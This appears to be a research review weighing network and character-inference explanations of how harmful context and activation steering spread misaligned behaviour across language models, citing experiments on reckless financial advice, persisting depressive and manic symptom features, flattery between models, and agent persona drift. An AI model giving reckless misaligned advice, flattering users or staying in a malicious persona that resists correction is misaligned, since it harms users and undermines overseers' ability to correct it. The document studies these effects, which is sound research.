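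| Topic of the harmful advice | Misaligned answers after examples | Misaligned answers after documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

The gaps were 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points, and examples did worse than documents in all 20 sets. The gaps hardly shrank when Liu and colleagues kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. Human raters who did not know which version an answer came from found similar gaps.

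This counts against the idea that harmful content activates related behavior simply by being in the context, because the documents contained the same advice. Character inference predicts the difference, because a series of reckless answers suggests that the next answer will come from the same source, while a document that quotes a reckless adviser isn't evidence that the assistant is reckless.

Liu and colleagues then varied the presentation further, using one set of finance answers:

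| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| Questions and answers, next answer left open | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of the assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

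The question-and-answer layout is therefore not enough by itself, and neither is the instruction, which produced no misaligned answers when the texts were safe ones on the same topics. In a separate finance experiment, a written description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, had about as much effect as harmful documents with the instruction (69% against 66%). Character inference easily explains this, because a description and a set of examples can point to the same character. But Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction-following also predicts much of what the experiments found, since a model told to continue the pattern in its examples will give harmful answers only if the examples are harmful.

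They also looked for an internal cause in another model, gpt-oss-20B. They found a direction in its activations that distinguished harmful text with the instruction from the other conditions. Steering the model along this direction did not reliably change how often it gave misaligned answers, so the direction may accompany the effect without causing it.

The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers to 10.9% of questions after the finance examples and to none after the documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a small gap with false statements and almost none with finance. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either version, but that screening used only 32 answers per condition, too few to rule out a rate of a few percent. A range of open-weight models showed no consistent gap.

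More examples did not always have more effect. In Gemini, the rate after finance examples was about 40% with two to eight examples but 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. This test used a single series of examples, so the result may depend on their content. Still, steadily accumulating evidence about a character would raise the rate, as would activating more nodes.

### Does a behavior count only if the model performs it?

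A network theorist can answthat the theory never predicted that training on documents would spread to other behaviors. The nodes of a personality network are behaviors, and a document that contains reckless advice is not reckless behavior by the model. Similarly, people get tired from losing sleep, not from reading about insomnia. If this reply is right, the gap between examples and documents shows that the nodes are the model's own behaviors, and both accounts predict that gap.

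The reply would be stronger if behavior in the assistant's own turns had spread. Liu and colleagues tested this by placing the harmful answers in a real chat history as the assistant's earlier replies. In another version, a software tool that the assistant had called returned the same answers. Only some of the final messages included the instruction to continue in the same way.

| Model and topic | Assistant's replies | Assistant's replies, with instruction | Tool output | Tool output, with instruction |
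| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 1.9% |

Without the instruction, eight reckless replies in the assistant's own turns had almost no effect on later answers. Gemini had given misaligned answers to the same 35 questions 53–68% of the time when examples were laid out as text inside one message. The chat history is the condition most like the conversations this report is about, and its result is a problem for both accounts. The assistant's earlier recklessness should have promoted other bad behavior if the network account is right, and the reckless replies should have been the best available evidence about the assistant if character inference is.

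An explanation based on character inference can assume a strong starting estimate that the speaker is the trained assistant, since the chat format identifies it as such, whereas a series of questions and answers inside a message could have been written by anyone. However, the estimate would have to be very strong. With the warm and cold characters from earlier, eight cold acts turn odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the warm character into odds of more than 600 to 1 against it. The model would also have to give the replies less weight than in this calculation, perhaps because it can tell, as in G. and Lindsey's experiments, that it did not write them.

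The network theorist can likewise say that a reply counts as a behavior only if the model produced it. Grok's results give this distinction some support, since the instruction worked on the assistant's replies but hardly at all on tool output. Gemini followed both about equally, so an instruction can lead it to follow text the assistant never produced about as much as the assistant's supposed earlier behavior.

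Training experiments also suggest that harmful text causes more misalignment when it reads like an assistant's answer. Vetter and colleagues took web documents that they had linked to misalignment features, wrote a matching user prompt for each, and fine-tuned models to reply with the cleaned-up text. At most 4.6% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and in that run 32% were incoherent. When the training data instead consisted of new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the documents, misalignment reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. Random documents treated the same way led to only 4.0% in the same model and setting, so the harmful content mattered too. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the form of the answers or the model-written phrasing made the difference.

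Conversations between two models limit the network theorist's reply. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compared how models talk to a copy of themselves with how they talk to other models. Partners of Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, which Claude also tends to do. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering. A model's behavior can therefore change in response to another model's behavior. Borsboom's theory allows for this, because the partner can be part of the external field. But a model that flatters a flattering partner may only be responding in kind, and the comparison does not show whether its own flattery then leads to other changes in its behavior.

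An experimenter could test the network theorist's reply directly with the sampling method described earlier. They would keep conversations in which a model happened to give reckless financial advice on its own, then compare its later answers on unrelated subjects with those that follow a sensible answer.

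## Clusters of states that keep themselves going

Eight reckless replies inserted into a chat history had almost no effect on a model's later answers. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025), by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, including Borsboom, found a clearer effect from a model's own answers. When they steered a model into expressing one symptom, such as anger, other symptoms appeared in its answers, and the symptoms often stayed after the steering stopped. The paper is the most direct application of Borsboom's theory of mental disorders to language models.

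### Symptoms as internal features

Lee and colleagues represent each symptom as a feature in the model's activations, and each causal connection as the influence of one feature on another at the next step. If these connections form loops, the symptoms could sustain one another, as Borsboom proposed for depression.

The revised version of the study follows twelve features of depression and mania. The model answers 30 questions and then rebuilds each answer from the other 29, over 50 steps. Steering is on for the first 25 steps and off for the last 25. The earlier version also included anxiety, and its 14 symptoms were pessimism, guilt, depressed mood, loss of interest, avoidance, anxiety, catastrophic thinking, irritability, aggression, anger, impulsivity, risk-seeking, grandiosity and manic mood.

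Lee and colleagues dropped symptoms that a language model cannot have, such as disturbed sleep. They also dropped apathy, because a lack of emotion is normal for an AI.

To find the features, Lee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero at any given time. Researchers usually have to work out afterwards what each number represents, but this version was supervised, meaning it learned from labeled examples so that particular numbers correspond to particular symptoms. GPT-4o-mini wrote the example sentences and GPT-4o labeled the symptoms in each. Lee and colleagues then steered the model toward a symptom by adding that symptom's direction to the activations, and they read the same direction's value to measure how strongly an answer expressed the symptom.

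### What happened when the steering stopped

The earlier version used Gemma-2-27B, which answered 22 questions at each step. Eight were general, such as what its emotions or goals were, and 14 asked directly about a symptom, as in "Do you have guilt?" While answering each question, the model saw its answers to the other 21 from the previous step, in random order, but not its previous answer to the same question. The experimenters steered the model for 50 steps, only while it answered the general questions, and then let it continue for another 50 without steering. They ran this ten times for each symptom.

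One published example shows how the effect spread. At step 1, while steered toward anger, the model complained of injustice in its general answers but denied being angry when asked directly. At step 2, it answered the direct question with "I feel anger." Nobody had steered that answer, so the change must have come from the angry answers in the context. When asked about catastrophic thinking, the model also described feeling trapped in a loop of mistreatment, though it still denied irritability and aggression.

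The features generally stayed inactive without steering. When one feature was steered, it often rose quickly and leveled off, and the others generally rose too. After step 50, the steered feature declined but often settled above zero, while the average of the others changed little.

The model saw only the previous step's answers, so from step 52 onward its context contained nothing written under steering. A symptom could last until step 100 only if the model kept expressing it in new answers. However, Lee and colleagues recorded each feature's highest value among the 22 answers at each step, so a symptom that remained in one answer could look as persistent as one that affected all of them.

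They then tried to end the state with instructions. At step 101, they promised the model a reward for positive answers, threatened a penalty for negative ones, told it to forget the earlier discussion, or told it to act like a normal AI without negative thoughts. When average activation at step 100 had been above 0.1 (on a scale where 1 is a feature's highest value in the training data), none of the instructions brought it close to zero, and it remained higher in cases where it had been higher before.

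The revised version reports that activation spread within the depression cluster and within the mania cluster, and that corrective instructions worked less well when several features were active together. The features also changed the model's decisions in simulations. In larger models, the estimated network had more links and the effects were stronger.

### The estimated network

To find out which symptoms influenced which, Lee and colleagues used an algorithm that tests whether one feature's value predicts another's at the next step, after controlling for other features. They repeated the analysis on 200 resampled versions of the data and kept only the links that appeared in at least 75% of the runs. The resulting network contained many loops.

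They fitted equations to the links and used them to predict runs left out of the fitting, explaining 55% of the variance on average. The equations also reproduced the spread and persistence in a simulation that started and stopped the steering as in the experiment, with a correlation of 0.59 between simulated and observed activations.

Steering the more central features activated the network more strongly, as Cramer and colleagues had predicted for personality components. Correlations alone could not test that prediction. But Lee and colleagues estimated centrality from the same steering runs they used to measure its effect. If steering toward pessimism happened to raise many other features in those runs, the algorithm would tend to give pessimism many links, making it appear both central and influential. Measuring the effect in new runs, with new combinations of steered features, would be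 a better test.

A more basic problem is that the algorithm assumes the features have no unmeasured common causes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and often hard to justify. If the model infers an unhappy character and that inference drives all 14 features, the algorithm can represent its influence only as links between the features.

### A character can keep itself going too

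Character inference also predicts that a state will persist after steering stops, because the model infers from its previous answers which character gave them. The earlier example of the warm and cold characters can show whether this is enough to sustain a state. The warm character again starts with odds of 99 to 1, and each character acts in its usual way 80% of the time. Suppose the model sees 21 answers from the previous step and nothing older.

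| Cold answers among the 21 in view | Chance that each new answer is cold | Expected cold answers out of 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% | 4 |
| 11 | 22% | 5 |
| 12 | 44% | 9 |
| 13 | 75% | 16 |
| 17 | 80% | 17 |

If 17 answers are cold, the model infers the cold character and produces about 17 cold answers at the next step. If ten are cold, the number falls back to about four. The tipping point is between 12 and 13. The cold state typically lasts for dozens of steps before chance variation tips the model back. Character inference can produce two stable states, as strong coupling can in an Ising model, even though no answer directly influences another within a character.

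It also explains why corrective instructions fail more often when more symptoms are active. Suppose an instruction to behave normally multiplies the odds of the warm character by 1,000. With 13 cold answers in the context, those odds rise from about 0.1 to 97, and only 21% of the new answers are cold. With 17 cold answers, they rise from about 0.0000015 to 0.0015, and 80% of the new answers are still cold. The instruction fails in the second case because the additional cold answers are further evidence against the warm character.

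Beckmann and Butlin make a similar proposal about activations. They suggest that the space of possible characters contains basins of attraction, which are regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving. Their best-supported example is the default assistant. As evidence for a second, malicious region, they cite a finding by Ududec and colleagues that a model that enters it during a conversation is hard to steer back. If such basins exist, the persistence in Lee and colleagues' experiment might come from a single character region, and the symptoms might be signs of that region.

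A network account makes a more specific prediction if it includes which symptoms are linked. Three closely linked symptoms should resist correction more than three unlinked ones with the same total activation. But closely linked symptoms often also form a believable character. For example, pessimism, guilt and low mood are easier to imagine in one person than guilt, grandiosity and impulsivity. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to choose groups of symptoms that people judge equally believable but that have different numbers of estimated links.

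### Could overlapping features look like links?

The features may also overlap, as sadness and anger did in the steering experiment described earlier. This is likely because many of the labeled sentences had more than one symptom label. Only 29% of the sentences labeled as anxious had no other symptom label. The figure was 37% for catastrophic thinking and 44% for anger, but 80% for aggression. A feature trained to respond to anxiety would therefore often have to respond to text that also expressed another symptom.

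When Lee and colleagues controlled for the other features' activations, steering toward a symptom was positively associated only with that symptom's feature. This shows that each direction has a distinct effect, but the features could still overlap. If the irritability feature responds partly to anger, for example, controlling for the anger feature removes that part of its response.

Overlap between features can make them appear linked from one step to the next. Suppose anger keeps 90% of its level from one step to the next, and the irritability feature registers 30% of whatever anger is present. The irritability feature will then register 27% of the previous step's anger, so anger will appear to lead to irritability even though irritability itself plays no part.

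| | Anger feature | Irritability feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First step | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Next step | 0.90 | 0.27 |

If the irritability readings also contain random noise, anger at one step predicts irritability at the next with a strength of 0.27, even after controlling for the earlier irritability reading. Irritability does not predict later anger after controlling for earlier anger. An algorithm would find a one-way causal link from anger to irritability, when there is only one persistent symptom and an imprecise measurement of another.

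Lee and colleagues' algorithm is vulnerable to this error because they allowed steering to affect only the targeted feature within the same step and required every link between features to take one step. These restrictions are reasonable if the features are distinct. If the features overlap, the algorithm will misclassify some of the immediate effect of steering as a delayed influence.

Overlap between the features does not explain all of the results. A fixed overlap would raise the other features as soon as steering began, but they generally continued to rise over several steps. Readers can also see the spread to unsteered answers in the text itself, without using the features. Once steering has stopped, however, a single lingering symptom could keep several overlapping features active. To estimate how much of the effect is overlap, an experimenter could measure all the features on fixed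 passages that human readers judge to express only anger, then subtract those readings from the experiment's. Human ratings of the answers would provide a second check.

Less noisy measurement could also account for some of the growth with model size. If larger models represent symptoms more clearly, their feature readings contain less noise, and an algorithm will detect weak links that it would miss in smaller models. The estimated network would then be denser even if the influences between symptoms were the same.

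### Pattern matching, persona modeling and semantic coherence

Lee and colleagues discuss three rival explanations and argue that each is either compatible with their own or less consistent with the data.

Pattern matching means the model continues whatever wording it has already produced. The design discourages simple copying because the model never sees its previous answer to the same question. In the earlier version, Lee and colleagues also told it to express thoughts that were not in the previous answers, but it often repeated itself anyway. By step 3 of the anger example, at least six of the eight general answers included the complaint that people treated the model like a "second-class language model". The model was still being steered then, so the repetition may partly reflect damage from steering, but copying across questions is clearly possible. Paraphrasing every answer before the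 next step would preserve the symptoms but break up the repeated wording. If the cluster still persisted, pattern matching would be a much weaker explanation.

Persona modeling is close to character inference. Lee and colleagues object that such explanations are hard to falsify, and the objection has some merit, because a character theorist can always add dimensions. But a specific version can be falsified. From step 51 onward, an experimenter could use Lu and colleagues' activation capping to keep the model near the assistant's usual position on one dimension of character. If the symptoms still sustained one another, an explanation based on that dimension would be wrong.

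Calling persona modeling "complementary" also weakens the case for a network. A depressed character might consist of thoughts that promote one another, in which case both descriptions are correct, or the inferred character might cause each thought separately. These two possibilities predict different results when an experimenter removes one symptom. A finding compatible with both possibilities cannot be evidence for the network over separate causation by the character.

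Semantic coherence is the tendency of text to stay on related subjects, so complaints about mistreatment naturally lead to talk of anger and hopelessness. The spread within depression and within mania fits this explanation, because the symptoms in each cluster are also close in meaning. The anger example fits less well, because at step 2 the model expressed catastrophic thinking but denied irritability, which is closer in meaning to anger. However, one answer from one run is not enough to settle whether semantic coherence explains the spread.

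A better test would present the same angry answers once as the model's own and once as quotations from someone else. If semantic coherence were enough, the quotations should produce as much spread as the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues' comparison of examples and documents suggests that the quotations would produce less, at least in Gemini, but that study did not use symptoms or repeated rewriting. If only the model's own answers had an effect, semantic coherence would lose support, but the network and character accounts would both remain possible.

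### From symptoms to personality traits

The most convincing links between symptoms of depression, such as the one from insomnia to fatigue, involve the body, so a language model cannot have them. The remaining symptoms are mainly thoughts and moods, and the links between these are harder to distinguish from links between the meanings of words.

The symptoms also have an obvious inactive state, because the model hardly expressed them without steering. The experimenters could therefore activate one and observe whether it faded. Agreeableness has no obvious inactive state, since a trained assistant is already agreeable, and making it disagreeable would involve suppressing some behaviors as well as activating others. The resulting state might persist for the same reason as a depressive one, but the symptom experiment doesn't show that it would.

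Most of the evidence is also self-report. As with personality questionnaires, consistent answers may not mean consistent behavior. The simulated decisions in the revised version partly answer this objection by showing that the features affect more than self-description. But steering toward risk-seeking could change a decision directly, without activating any linked symptom. To study personality, an experimenter could steer toward curtness, count dismissive replies and refusals in ordinary tasks, and then check whether those behaviors continued after the steering stopped.

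### Restoring an agent's self-description

A related question is whether an agent with a stored memory returns to its earlier behavior when someone changes its description of itself and later changes it back. Tallam (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini in *Layered Mutability*. One description told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty, and the other told it to be concise and decisive. A user who preferred quick answers sent the agent repeated messages, and the agent decided which of these interactions to store in memory. It then advised on five ambiguous problems, such as a suspicious payment. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the agent's answers showed the decisive style, from 1 to 7.

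| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | From the decisive period | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | From the decisive period | 5.4 |

Restoring the careful description removed only 1.6 of the 5 points, so 3.4 points, or 68% of the change, remained. Tallam calls this "identity hysteresis", and it resembles Borsboom's idea of a disorder that outlasts its cause. But the user's messages included requests to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. If the agent stored those requests, it was still following instructions to be decisive after its self-description had changed back, and in Borsboom's terms an outside cause would still have been present. The experiment lacks a comparison agent that kept the careful description throughout but received the same messages and stored the same memories. If that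 agent also scored about 5.4, the temporary change of description would have had no lasting effect of its own.

A second experiment, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, measured how much the text differed instead of using the judge's ratings. For each of ten tasks, Tallam compared the replies with those of an agent that had the original description and no memory. Restoring the description reduced the difference in meaning by only about 20% for both models.

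Tallam acknowledges another possible explanation for this result, which is that almost any change to the context can alter a reply. That explanation is especially strong here because the memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, prepared in advance and unrelated to the tasks. After the restoration, the input contained the original description, these 50 items and the task. Nothing in it came from the period with the edited description, so an agent whose description had never changed would have received the same input.

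The memory probably also affected style. GPT-4o-mini's replies averaged 1,580 characters without the memory and 575 with the restored description and the 50 brief items. The model may have imitated the items' length. So while both experiments show that memory can change what an agent does under a restored description, neither shows that a changed personality persisted after its causes were gone.

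Restoring a description worked much better in another study. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun referring to Paul as someone else. The software had supplied Paul's description only on the first turn of a session, although the conversation history remained. In reconstructed sessions, restoring the description while keeping the history made the agent speak as Paul again in all ten cases.

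The conversation history could also keep the agent acting as Paul for a while. When the persona description was missing, the agent continued as Paul in all 20 sessions after a conversation with many references to the persona, but treated Paul as someone else in eight of ten sessions after a single automated status check. More status checks did not raise the failure rate, so evidence against Paul gradually building up does not explain the change well.

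Normal behavior was a poor guide to which identity an agent reported. Some agents resumed normal conversation after the user corrected them, but when Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these who they were speaking as, only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that still had the description. An experiment that measured only whether the conversation looked normal would have counted many of the corrected agents as fully recovered.

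Together with the symptom experiment, these cases suggest that the content of the earlier text matters more than its presence. Paul's history was largely compatible with the restored description, whereas Tallam's user had asked for the opposite of what it required. Lee and colleagues' corrective instructions likewise conflicted with earlier answers that were full of symptoms.

### Removing the earlier answers

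The simplest control for the symptom experiment would be to stop the steering and delete all the earlier answers. The model would then receive the same input as an unsteered model at step 1, so the symptoms would predictably disappear, apart from random variation. Tallam makes the same point about a planned control that restores the original description and clears the memory, which makes the input identical to the baseline's.

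Deleting the earlier answers would not show whether they work through links between symptoms or through an inferred character, because deletion removes both influences. Replacing them with neutral text of the same length would be slightly more informative, because it would test whether a long history has an effect of its own. Tallam's planned study includes such a filler condition.

Removing only some of the answers could distinguish the accounts. In the warm-and-cold example, suppose 17 of the 21 answers are cold and an experimenter replaces some of them with neutral text. The model stays cold after five replacements and needs about 11 to return reliably to warmth. It doesn't matter which cold answers the experimenter replaces, because each is equally strong evidence. In a network, replacing a few answers that express a central symptom could end the state, while replacing the same number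 that express peripheral symptoms would not. Real symptoms differ in how much they reveal about a character, so the experimenter would first have to measure each symptom's effect alone and then compare groups of equal strength.

The reverse experiment would remove the text and keep the activations. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes a suitable method, which stores what a user said in one conversation as a change in activations and replays it in a later conversation without the original words. An experimenter could record the activations produced by a set of angry answers and impose them for only one step on a model with an empty history. If anger and the other symptoms returned in new answers and persisted, the original wording would not be necessary to start the state. Repeating this with the character directions removed from the recorded activations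 would show whether the symptoms could restart the cluster without those directions.
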